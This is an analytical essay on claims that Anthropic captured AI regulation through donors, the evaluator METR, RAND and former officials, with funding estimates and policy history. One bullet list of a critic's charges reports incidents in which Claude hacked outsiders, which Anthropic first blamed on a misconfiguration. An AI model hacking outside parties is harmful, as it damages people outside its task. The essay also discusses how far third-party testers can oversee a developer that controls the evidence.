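If Zarkesh is right, greed and conviction could lead to the same decisions, so the distinction between them matters less than either side supposes. It still matters for the formal charge, which requires intent. A person who reasons as Zarkesh describes never knowingly works against the public, because at every step the public interest seems to require that Anthropic stay ahead, but the harm could be just as large.

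The critics also answer that a shared outlook is itself a form of capture, as Kwak's work on bank regulators suggests. If the officials, advisers and testers all learned to think about AI in the same circles as Anthropic's founders, the company has little need to lobby them, because they will already find its arguments obvious. Those who favor the common-cause account can hardly dispute the shared outlook, since their explanation depends on it.

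People who share a fear of AI do not necessarily want Anthropic to prosper. To someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, a company that builds it quickly is a threat, however well its founders behave. The regulators Kwak describes came to see banks as the banks saw themselves. If the same thing had happened here, the advisers and testers would see Anthropic as it sees itself, but in the autumn of 2026 many people who agreed with the company about the danger were furious with it.

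### Would METR pass an accountant's test?

On 16 September, four days after Amodei proposed putting METR staff inside Anthropic, Gyges asked whether METR could meet the legal standard for an accountant who audits a company. By his account, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, and the rules also bar such a history between the managers who control the accountant's career and the client's managers. Gyges thought that METR employees who dealt with Anthropic would probably have to stand aside under such a rule. He suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts, or sue him for saying it had them.

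He also thought METR was too small even to record what Anthropic was doing, and wrote that METR's staff would know the company could remove them if they did not "play nice". He pointed out that societies let industries regulate themselves mostly in entertainment, where film and video game ratings exist because state control would raise questions of free speech. Amodei claims that AI threatens human survival, which film studios don't claim about films.

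The comparison with accountancy favours accountants less than Gyges suggests. Accountants take fees from the companies they audit. METR says it takes nothing from the AI companies it evaluates except free use of their models, so it is arguably stricter about payment than the profession Gyges holds up as an example. How the two compare on personal ties depends on details about its current staff that METR has not disclosed.

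METR clearly has less authority than a listed company's auditors. Such a company can dismiss its auditors, but the law requires it to find others, and a public quarrel with an auditor alarms investors. If Anthropic dismissed METR, it would break only its own promise. METR had already disclaimed the title of auditor in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, partly because its early pilots took place under non-disclosure agreements. Gyges is therefore holding METR to Amodei's description of it. Still, the outside review he proposes would be inexpensive, and readers can think it a good idea without accepting the rest of his essay.

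### Calvin's question and Amodei's reply

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would have overridden important state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised changes. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) described the bill as reading like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Hashim's article appeared in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving and so, in Bass's loop, should have been among the last publications to attack the company.

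In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everyone, suspected that Anthropic feared a government able to enforce rules against it more than one unable to enforce them against anybody. His view that Anthropic wanted light rules for itself is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and almost the reverse of Sacks's charge that it wants heavy rules to keep rivals out. Mowshowitz also printed a milder view from Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than it should have been. Bullock noted that it might be sensible to limit emergency powers if one expected a president to use them against a company he disliked.

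Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that officials had wanted to see what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few offices, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that such a draft becomes the starting point for negotiation, so offering a weak one is a mistake even if the company would like something stronger.

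Nathan Calvin then asked a broader question, which was what kind of company Anthropic is. Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. He gave nine examples, which Mowshowitz listed:

- Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion worth of computing, let Claude "lead" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research.
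- Its latest safety policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. It was also the first company to write a second, weaker framework, with nothing binding on models it uses internally.
- It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from this. After the White House accord on AI in September it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". And it circulated the draft bill.

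Amodei answered at length. He thanked Calvin and said that something would be wrong if companies as large as Anthropic did not receive harsh criticism almost every day. By Mowshowitz's summary, he treated the first group as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, defended the changes of policy as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He spent most of the reply on a list of his own, of things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at commercial cost:

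- It had helped to pass SB 53, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It had put such strict filters on biological questions that biologists joked about them and competitors advertised their own looser ones.
- It had its first models of the Mythos class in February and held back general release until June, so that a limited group of partners could strengthen their defences against hacking. Amodei thought this gave up a good part of a lead of several months.
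- It had called in June for the government to have the power to block the release of models.
- It had taken a public stand in its dispute with the Department of War in February.
- It had supported limits on chip exports to China, against the views of partners it depends on, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Actions like these are evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not have taken them, and some meet that test better than others. Sacks cites SB 53 as an example of the capture strategy, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has such a strategy. The same goes for a government power to block releases. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese military. The filters on biology and the delay of Mythos are much better evidence, because Anthropic lost customers or time and neither action imposed anything on a rival. But a company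 might also have done both because it feared being blamed if something went wrong.

Mowshowitz welcomed Amodei's detailed reply and agreed that several of the choices were expensive, but he did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". He thought other considerations had forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. His overall verdict depended on how hard it is to make AI safe. If competent, careful engineering is enough, he thought, Anthropic has some sloppy habits to fix and could well succeed. If the problem goes much deeper, the outlook is grim for everyone, and Anthropic's good record relative to its competitors is little comfort.

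This rests on a disagreement about what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the theory that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible and other companies then copy them. He told Calvin that this works far better when the company doing it is at the frontier. His second essay gives the example of recruits who join because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the story but suspected that some recruits name the practice because they want to fit in. He also argued that a company can race to the top from second place. If so, the strategy gives Anthropic much less reason to stay ahead and removes most of the excuse for the compromises that worried Zarkesh.

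In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that "commercial success is extremely useful for policy influence". A supporter of Sacks could quote the second point as an admission of regulatory capture. CA23 objects that Anthropic appears to be racing to build the most capable AI it can control, planning to use its lead for safety research when it gets there, and that this lead is likely to be less than a month.

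### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations can overlap. A common cause might explain the ties, weak checks might explain the present state of oversight, and a company might also attempt capture. But we would expect different evidence from each, and METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn shows how mixed the evidence can be.

In November, METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A captured tester would have little reason to volunteer that. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said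 it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A single report can't show which explanation is right. Even a company that wanted a compliant tester would accept some unwelcome findings, because a tester that never criticised it wouldn't be credible. The predictions in the table are therefore about patterns across many grants, bills and reports.

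| Explanation | Money | Policy disagreements | Published test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Grants go to groups that are useful to Anthropic, and a group that seriously damages it loses support | Funded groups side with Anthropic when its profits are at stake, even against other safety advocates | Testers treat Claude more gently than rival models, and soften or delay findings that could cost Anthropic sales |
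| Common cause | Grants for AI safety began before Anthropic, go to its critics as well, and would continue if it failed | Funded groups agree with Anthropic about the danger, and oppose it when its business interests conflict with safety | Testers are about equally severe with every company, because they fear all advanced models |
| Weak checks | Cleaner funding would help a little, but a tester with no tie to the donors would still lack power over Anthropic | Groups criticise Anthropic freely, and it changes only what it chooses to change | Unwelcome conclusions appear, but Anthropic controls much of the evidence and nobody can compel it to act on them |

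## Does the money make testers and policy groups depend on Anthropic?

In this section, a group depends on Anthropic if it would lose much of its income when the company does badly or when the group offends it. Judging this for METR, Horizon and RAND requires knowing how much Anthropic stock their donors own, what share of the donors' wealth that stock makes up, and what share of each group's money those donors supply. Some of these figures are public, some are estimates, and a few of the most important are unknown.

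### The size of the stake

Nearly every estimate of what Moskovitz and Tuna own goes back to Forbes. According to Forbes reporting relayed by Protos, the couple moved their Anthropic shares early in 2025 into a nonprofit vehicle that Forbes did not name. By November 2025 Forbes valued the shares at $500 million, and it later estimated the holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. At the $965 billion investor valuation that Anthropic (2026) announced in May, 0.8 per cent would be worth $7.7 billion. Ahead of the November listing, people familiar with the plans expected a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. At the lower figure, 0.8 per cent would be worth $12 billion.

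The two Forbes estimates are consistent only if Forbes valued the shares at about the time the couple gave them away, which it may have done. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, gives Anthropic's valuation as $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Half a billion dollars is about 0.8 per cent of the March valuation but only about 0.27 per cent of the September one.

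| Valuation of Anthropic | Value of a 0.27% holding | Value of a 0.8% holding |
|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $0.17 billion | $0.49 billion |
| $183 billion (September 2025) | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $2.6 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (low end expected for the listing) | $4.1 billion | $12 billion |

Bass wrote that the stake was worth more than $7.7 billion, but Forbes gave that figure as a maximum. The last two rows are also slightly too high if Forbes calculated its percentage before the latest share issues, because new shares reduce existing holders' percentages. Anthropic sold $65 billion of new shares in May, about 6.7 per cent of the company. It then offered another 801 million shares at the listing, which would raise about $59 billion at the middle of the price range. Together those sales would cut a holding of 0.8 per cent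 to about 0.72 per cent, and its value from $12 billion to a little under $11 billion.

The prospectus does little to settle the percentage, because American rules require a company to name only its directors, its senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and Moskovitz and Tuna are far below that. But the plan for the sale limits how much they could have sold. According to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report of the filing, existing shareholders offered 24 million shares, and each of the seven founders accounted for slightly more than 3.3 million of those. That leaves fewer than a million shares for everybody else, worth less than $70 million. Unless the foundation sold privately earlier, it went into the listing with nearly its whole stake.

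The foundation that Moskovitz says holds the shares is probably Good Ventures, whose latest available filing groups private holdings into general categories. Alexander Berger's point that Coefficient Giving is separate is less reassuring because the two organisations share directors. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page of tax records, lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan as the foundation's three directors. All three also sit on Coefficient Giving's listed board, where the other two members are Berger and Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic.

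### Most of the portfolio?

Bass also claimed that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Dividing $7.7 billion by the $10.1 billion of assets in the latest filing gives 76 per cent, but this does not prove the claim because the two figures come from different years.

Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page on a fundraising database, dates the $10.1 billion filing to 2026, but the filing probably covers the year to June 2025, since its grants include money for a research training cohort in the winter of 2024–25. Another database, GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, labels as 2024 a filing whose assets match the year to June 2023, so these sites seem to date filings a year late. Anthropic was still valued at $61.5 billion in June 2025, so even a 0.8 per cent holding made up only about 5 per cent of the foundation's assets.

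The shares have since risen much faster than anything else the foundation is likely to own. Excluding $0.5 billion for Anthropic, the foundation had about $9.6 billion of other assets. If their value had not changed, a 0.8 per cent stake in Anthropic would have been about 45 per cent of the total in May 2026 and 56 per cent at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. With the smaller holding, the proportions are 21 and 29 per cent. Bass's claim is therefore true only if the foundation holds the full 0.8 per cent and Anthropic is worth more than $1.2 trillion. It was probably wrong when he made it in September, but the listing may have made it right. If the other assets have grown, as they did in most earlier years, Anthropic's proportion is lower.

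Good Ventures was rich long before the Anthropic shares moved in 2025. Its filings on ProPublica show that by June 2024 it had received about $6.1 billion in contributions and spent about $1.6 billion on its charitable work. A CNBC interview that Newsio reposted put Moskovitz's fortune at more than $12 billion, most of it from Facebook. The 2023 grants to Horizon and RAND came before the shares moved, so none of that money came from Anthropic stock. Moskovitz owned the shares privately at the time, but he could have made all of those grants if Anthropic had never existed.

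However, Anthropic's success has made a lot of new grants possible, and every organisation that hopes for one gains from a high share price. American law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets each year. On a stake of $7.7 billion that is about $385 million, slightly more than the $377 million that Good Ventures spent on charity in the year to June 2024. On a stake of $2.6 billion it is about $130 million. Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI, as Good Ventures' largest recent grants include millions for mosquito nets in Nigeria and for vaccines.

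Jaan Tallinn may have more at stake in Anthropic than Moskovitz does. Äripäev reports that the 2021 round valued the company at $623 million, that the size of his holding is not public, and that later rounds diluted it considerably. At that valuation, a hypothetical $10 million investment would have bought about 1.6 per cent. If later rounds had cut that holding by three-quarters, it would still have been worth almost $4 billion in May 2026. Äripäev had estimated his whole fortune at €474 million in 2024. He may have sold some shares, but his wealth probably follows Anthropic's price closely.

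### Who pays METR

Only a small part of METR's money has a documented path from an Anthropic investor.

| Money | Amount | Giver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to the Alignment Research Center, 2022 | $1.515 million | Open Philanthropy | Documented, but METR's team was only part of the centre |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $752,000 | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Documented as a maximum |
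| Project Canary, 2024 | About $38 million, shared with RAND | The Audacious Project | Documented; METR's part unknown |
| Grant through a RAND programme | $10 million | RAND, with Coefficient Giving as a possible original source | Reported by Gyges; origin uncertain |
| Commitments announced in August 2026 | About $71 million | Not named | Amount documented; donors unknown |

The Audacious Project is a group of donors convened by the conference organisation TED. RAND (2024) announced the project's grant for Project Canary, which was to develop tests for dangerous abilities, and named backers including the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR describes this as its first funding on an institutional scale. Because RAND and METR were already sharing this money, the $10 million from a RAND programme may also have originated with the Audacious Project, rather than with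 Coefficient Giving as Gyges theorises.

METR announced the $71 million in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026 but did not say who had promised it, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The 2022 grants to METR's parent and the money from Tallinn's fund, the two sums most clearly traceable to Anthropic investors, equal about 2 per cent and 1 per cent of $71 million. If none of the new donors had ties to Anthropic, METR would hardly depend on the company's investors. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had promised most of the $71 million through intermediaries, Bass would be largely right about the money, though still wrong about the payroll.

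METR's published list of supporters clarifies this only a little, because it gives names but no amounts and includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine gifts from many people. The list also includes Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's first round. The critics seem to have missed this connection, though it fits Sacks's complaint about investors better than a degree from Oxford does. Schmidt made his fortune at Google, so his giving does not depend on Anthropic's success.

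Protos doubled the $71 million to get annualized commitments of $142 million. This is misleading because donors often pay commitments over several years, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months. Spending gives a better idea of METR's size. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a machine-written summary on a grants database, lists an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million in 2025. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, the new commitments would last more than four years.

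METR will presumably spend faster than that now it has the money, but hiring limits how fast. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite what it had raised. An organisation short of staff but not cash is comparatively well placed to refuse a donor. According to the Impala summary, no single source supplied half or more of METR's revenue. If that is right, the $10 million that Gyges found must have arrived over more than one year, since otherwise it would have been nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total.

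### METR's funding rules

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but the donation rule in its *Why donate?* does not mention outside shareholders. Tallinn, who may own billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, can support METR through his fund, while an Anthropic engineer may not give it $100. There is some reason to treat them differently, because an employee's pay and career depend on the company in a way that an investor's do not, but a large investor has much more money at stake. METR also recommends giving through every.org, a website that passes on donations in batches, so the rule on employees probably relies partly on donors following it.

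It is hard to judge how much the exception for free model access matters, because METR has not published what the tokens are worth. Since the autumn Anthropic has also lent six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This is closer to lending a tax inspector a desk than to a payment, because investigators have to work where the evidence is. The tokens are more like a subsidy, because METR uses them for its own research as well as for testing the companies that supply them.

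The listing will give Anthropic's founders and staff far more cash to donate. At $74 a share, each of the seven founders stood to receive about $250 million from the listing. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the same share of this money would come to about $1.4 billion, nearly four times what Good Ventures spent on charity in the year to June 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that other employees had promised shares that could be worth billions and that Anthropic would match their gifts. Any testing or policy group that takes this money will depend on Anthropic far more directly than a grantee of Good Ventures does.

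### Horizon, RAND and the other policy groups

Horizon's link to Moskovitz and Tuna is the clearest, since Good Ventures supplied 39 per cent of its recorded grants up to 2024. Almost half came through funds that can hide the giver. Horizon's income since then is harder to trace. Kindora lists fifty Good Ventures grants from the latest filing, the smallest of them $1.49 million, and neither Horizon nor METR is among the recipients. So if Good Ventures gave Horizon anything in the year of that filing, it was probably much less than in 2023. The list does include $3 million for the "ARC Research Institute" in Palo Alto, but that appears to be a biology institute, not the Alignment Research Center.

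The filing that GrantExec describes lists $10.5 million for RAND, and the latest filing lists two grants totalling $4.5 million. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, largely from American government agencies, so this is around 1 per cent of its income. The proportion is bound to be higher for the people at RAND who work on AI, and they could depend on the donor even if RAND as a whole does not. RAND has not published a breakdown that would let anyone calculate that proportion.

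CSET, the Georgetown centre, received $17.9 million, the largest single grant in GrantExec's filing. Judging by money alone, it probably depends on the donors more than Horizon or RAND does, though critics of Anthropic have lately given it less attention.

Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests of AI ability, lists the date, purpose and amount of each grant it receives in *Our funding*. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two grants in 2026 total less than $650,000. Anyone worried about donor influence can see that Epoch AI relies heavily on Coefficient Giving and take that into account when reading its work. METR does not publish this kind of information, and could end most of the argument about its own funding by publishing a similar list.

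### If Anthropic's value fell

A rough estimate of how much of its income a group could lose is the fraction that comes from Good Ventures multiplied by the fraction of Good Ventures' wealth that is in Anthropic. Anthropic makes up 29 to 56 per cent of that wealth at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as calculated above. The table assumes the worst case, in which the shares become worthless and the foundation cuts every grant in proportion. If the share price halved instead, the losses would be half as large.

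| Group | Income from Good Ventures | Income lost if Anthropic became worthless | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 39% of recorded grants, 2022–24 | 11 to 22%; up to 48% if the anonymous donors are equally exposed | Estimated |
| RAND | Around 1% | Less than 1% | Estimated |
| METR | Not disclosed | Anywhere from nothing to 56% | Unknown |

METR's range is so wide because the upper end assumes that everyone behind the $71 million has the highest exposure to Anthropic estimated for Good Ventures. That is very unlikely, given the other supporters METR names. Even in that case, METR would keep about $31 million, enough to fund the three lines of work it described in 2025 for about two years, so it would have to shrink its plans but would not close. The loss could be larger only if donors such as Tallinn, who may be much more exposed than Good Ventures, promised a large part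 of the $71 million.

Foundations do not necessarily cut grants in proportion. Good Ventures could protect its AI grants and spend less on something else, or do the reverse. When FTX collapsed in 2022, groups that had counted on Bankman-Fried's foundation lost all of the promised money within days, because the foundation had little funding apart from FTX. Good Ventures has billions of dollars in other assets, so a crash at Anthropic would hurt its grantees without ruining them. Bass's claim that METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did is therefore wrong about the largest donor he named.

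His argument also requires METR to lose money by criticising Anthropic, but the effect would be tiny. If a harsh METR report took 10 per cent off Anthropic's value, which would be an extraordinary result for one report, Good Ventures would lose $1.2 billion on a 0.8 per cent stake. At a 5 per cent payout, it would have about $60 million a year less to give to all its causes. If METR received one-fiftieth of the foundation's giving, which nothing on record suggests, METR would lose $1.2 million a year. A donor who was angry with METR could do it far more harm by cancelling a grant.

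METR could depend on Anthropic even without taking its money. METR could replace a lost donor with others on its list, or with donors like those behind the Audacious Project. A commenter on Barnes's fundraising post argued that the Audacious Project grant showed METR could raise money outside effective altruism. But no other donor could replace Anthropic's internal records, its unreleased models or its staff's willingness to answer questions. Without them, METR would still have access to other companies, but it couldn't do the work for which Amodei proposed it.

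## Did donor-funded people shape the testing rules?

RAND looks like one of the groups least dependent on Good Ventures for income, but its staff had the best-documented role in a federal AI rule.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. As Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) summarise it, developers of large AI models had to share their safety tests and other critical information with the government, and agencies had to set standards for testing. Both provisions were in section 4. The reporting duty started at 10^26 computing operations in training, probably more than any model then on the market had used. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, had to write the testing guidelines. The order did not require companies to get permission to build or release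 a model.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Lawyers at Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order named no specific power under the act. They thought the most relevant was the power to obtain information for studies of the industrial base, which would be a poor legal basis for requiring a licence.

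Shortly before the signing, Jason Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key White House action expected the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. In December, Politico reported that a senior RAND information scientist, apparently Jeff Alstott, and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4. RAND's spokesman described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), he also said that RAND's job is to research important topics and share the results.

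These accounts differ on how much RAND contributed. Matheny had some reason to exaggerate to his own staff, since think tanks like to show that governments use their work, and the spokesman had a reason to play it down. Either way, RAND staff helped write a federal rule while Matheny, their chief executive, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had no financial stake in the company, but this is still the clearest conflict of interest in the RAND case.

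Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to show what difference RAND had made. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in testimony to the Senate. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the recommendations were to be adopted without RAND. If each had a 90 per cent chance because other people were asking for the same thing, all six would appear about half the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If each had a 50 per cent chance, all six would appear one time in 64, and RAND's part would look much larger. These chances are invented and assume that the six recommendations were independent. Cruz did not say how many recommendations from other witnesses the order also matched. Alstott also testified only six weeks before the signing,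 so he may have recommended things he already knew were coming.

Parts of the letter are wrong. Cruz described Matheny as a current trustee nine months after he had left, and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been. His main complaint was that the order would let officials control what AI could tell Americans, which has little to do with Anthropic's profits, but he also wrote that the order would protect established AI companies.

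The order would probably have covered testing even without RAND. In July 2023 the White House had already persuaded the leading companies to promise to test their models and share information about risks. RAND's drafts may have mattered more in turning some of those promises into a legal duty. Matheny and Alstott had both wanted licensing and didn't get it, though a president could hardly have used a power to collect information to require licences.

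The answer also depends on which people we suppose were not involved. Ben Buchanan was working on AI policy in the White House and had come from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Without RAND, he and others could have supplied similar ideas, but it is much harder to say what section 4 would have looked like if nobody from CSET or RAND had worked on the subject.

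### NIST's planned award to RAND

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to carry out much of the order. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that on 14 December members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to ask how it would fund and oversee the institute, and complained that it had planned research grants without announcing a competition. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, the worry centred on a grant to RAND that was still only potential in early 2024.

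In this case, the money would have gone from the government to RAND. The risk was that RAND would help define how the government tests AI without competing for the work. But RAND's access guaranteed little. Matheny had testified to the same House Science Committee (2023) that June, and six months later the committee's leaders were questioning an award to his institute.

The lawmakers who objected to how NIST chose its partners weren't opposed to the government testing AI models. Ten weeks after the letter, Zoe Lofgren, who had led it for the Democrats, joined a request for another $10 million for the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Haley Stevens's office.

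### Paul Christiano at the AI Safety Institute

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced that Paul Christiano would lead the institute's work on AI safety. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion* reproduces the announcement, in which the department credited him with starting the testing project now housed at METR. Until that month he had been one of the trustees with the power to choose part of Anthropic's board, and the institute he joined would work with Anthropic on testing.

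The appointment had leaked some weeks earlier. Two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared that Christiano's links with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that managers had rushed him through the hiring process. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's order required the institute to study chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that. He also sympathised with the staff, because NIST was used to careful measurement and had no experience testing for hypothetical dangers.

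The reports of a revolt at NIST come from two unnamed people. After the announcement, Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was thinking of leaving. The Commerce Department doesn't comment on staffing, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone resigned.

Christiano probably had little influence on what the institute worked on, since the order had set its main tasks before he arrived. He could have influenced how it tested models. NIST can't compel companies to do anything, but a Congress that wanted compulsory tests would probably start from what NIST had already written, so that influence might matter for a long time. According to Fortune (2025), the companies that agreed to help the institute included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta, but not Elon Musk's companies.

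### Officials who joined Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, later joined Anthropic. So did Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology and national security at the White House. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer and business adviser writing for Blaze Media, cites Chhabra and Kelly as evidence that the company "knows its way around Washington".

Such moves can distort policy before an official leaves, if the official favours a company in the hope of a job there, or afterwards, if former colleagues give the official easier access. The best candidate for favourable treatment beforehand concerns exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic wants the government to restrict. Buchanan played an important part in designing those limits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes government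 papers showing that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House from CSET. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so, unlike the Horizon fellows in Congress, he was ultimately paid by taxpayers.

Buchanan said he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The timing of the first broad chip controls, released in October 2022, supports his account. Anthropic was then less than two years old and had nothing on sale, so an official hoping for a lucrative job in AI would have had more reason to favor other companies.

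Donald Trump was president when Anthropic made the hires, and they gave the company little obvious access in Washington. The appointments annoyed Trump's advisers, and his administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports after Anthropic had asked it to keep the controls. The hires could help Anthropic more under a Democratic president. They are also less typical than the critics imply. According to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, most of Biden's senior AI officials moved to universities and think tanks.

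### What became of the rules

By October 2024, federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions that Biden's executive order on AI required in its first year, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (BABL AI, *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order*), less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Congress also failed to produce a major AI package, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), and it passed no licensing law. The House Science Committee did approve several AI bills, including one for a permanent federal centre to evaluate AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Staff at the AI Safety Institute were soon expecting to lose their jobs.

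In May 2025 the leaders of both parties on the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a bigger role in tracking Chinese AI. The next month the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security and foreign models. So an administration that distrusted the donors' network kept a federal testing office, which suggests that support for testing never depended entirely on that network.

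The same administration came close to a much stricter rule in 2026. Encode, the group that campaigned for SB 53, described press reports that the White House was considering an order requiring companies to get government testing and approval before releasing models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval. Officials were meeting technology companies at the time about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that might threaten cybersecurity. If Anthropic influenced the proposal, it probably did so by building Mythos and warning people about it, not through a fellow in a government office.

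Trump did not sign. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key part in talking him out of what appears to be the same order. If Kahn is right, the best-known critic of regulatory capture helped the head of an AI company stop an AI rule. Whether that is capture depends on whether the public would have been better off with the order, as it does for RAND.

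On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators 17 days earlier, so the timing fits the idea that he influenced the accord. The content supports that idea less well, because American law already uses internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to police company accounts, and anyone drafting in a hurry might have copied them from there. Meta and Nvidia, which had both backed the campaign against strict AI rules, also signed. To attribute the auditor clause to donor-funded people, a critic would need to show who proposed it and that the accord would otherwise have left it out.

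### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic did very little lobbying in the years when the federal rules were being debated. OpenSecrets, which compiles disclosure records, gives these totals for federal lobbying from 2020 to early 2025.

| Company | Federal lobbying, $ million | Multiple of Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90.9 | 65 |
| Amazon | 84.5 | 60 |
| Google | 58.2 | 42 |
| Microsoft | 44.2 | 32 |
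| Palantir | 17.3 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 1 |

The multiples overstate the difference in lobbying on AI. The large companies also lobby on privacy, antitrust and tax, and Anthropic did not exist in 2020. OpenAI, which spent nearly twice as much as Anthropic, is a fairer comparison.

The table also leaves out philanthropy, the main channel the critics complain about. Open Philanthropy's two grants to CSET came to $97 million, more than Meta's lobbying total. Research grants aren't lobbying, and most of a university centre's work has no bearing on any particular bill. Still, anyone who compares Anthropic's $1.4 million with Meta's $90.9 million to show that the network is weak should include the grants.

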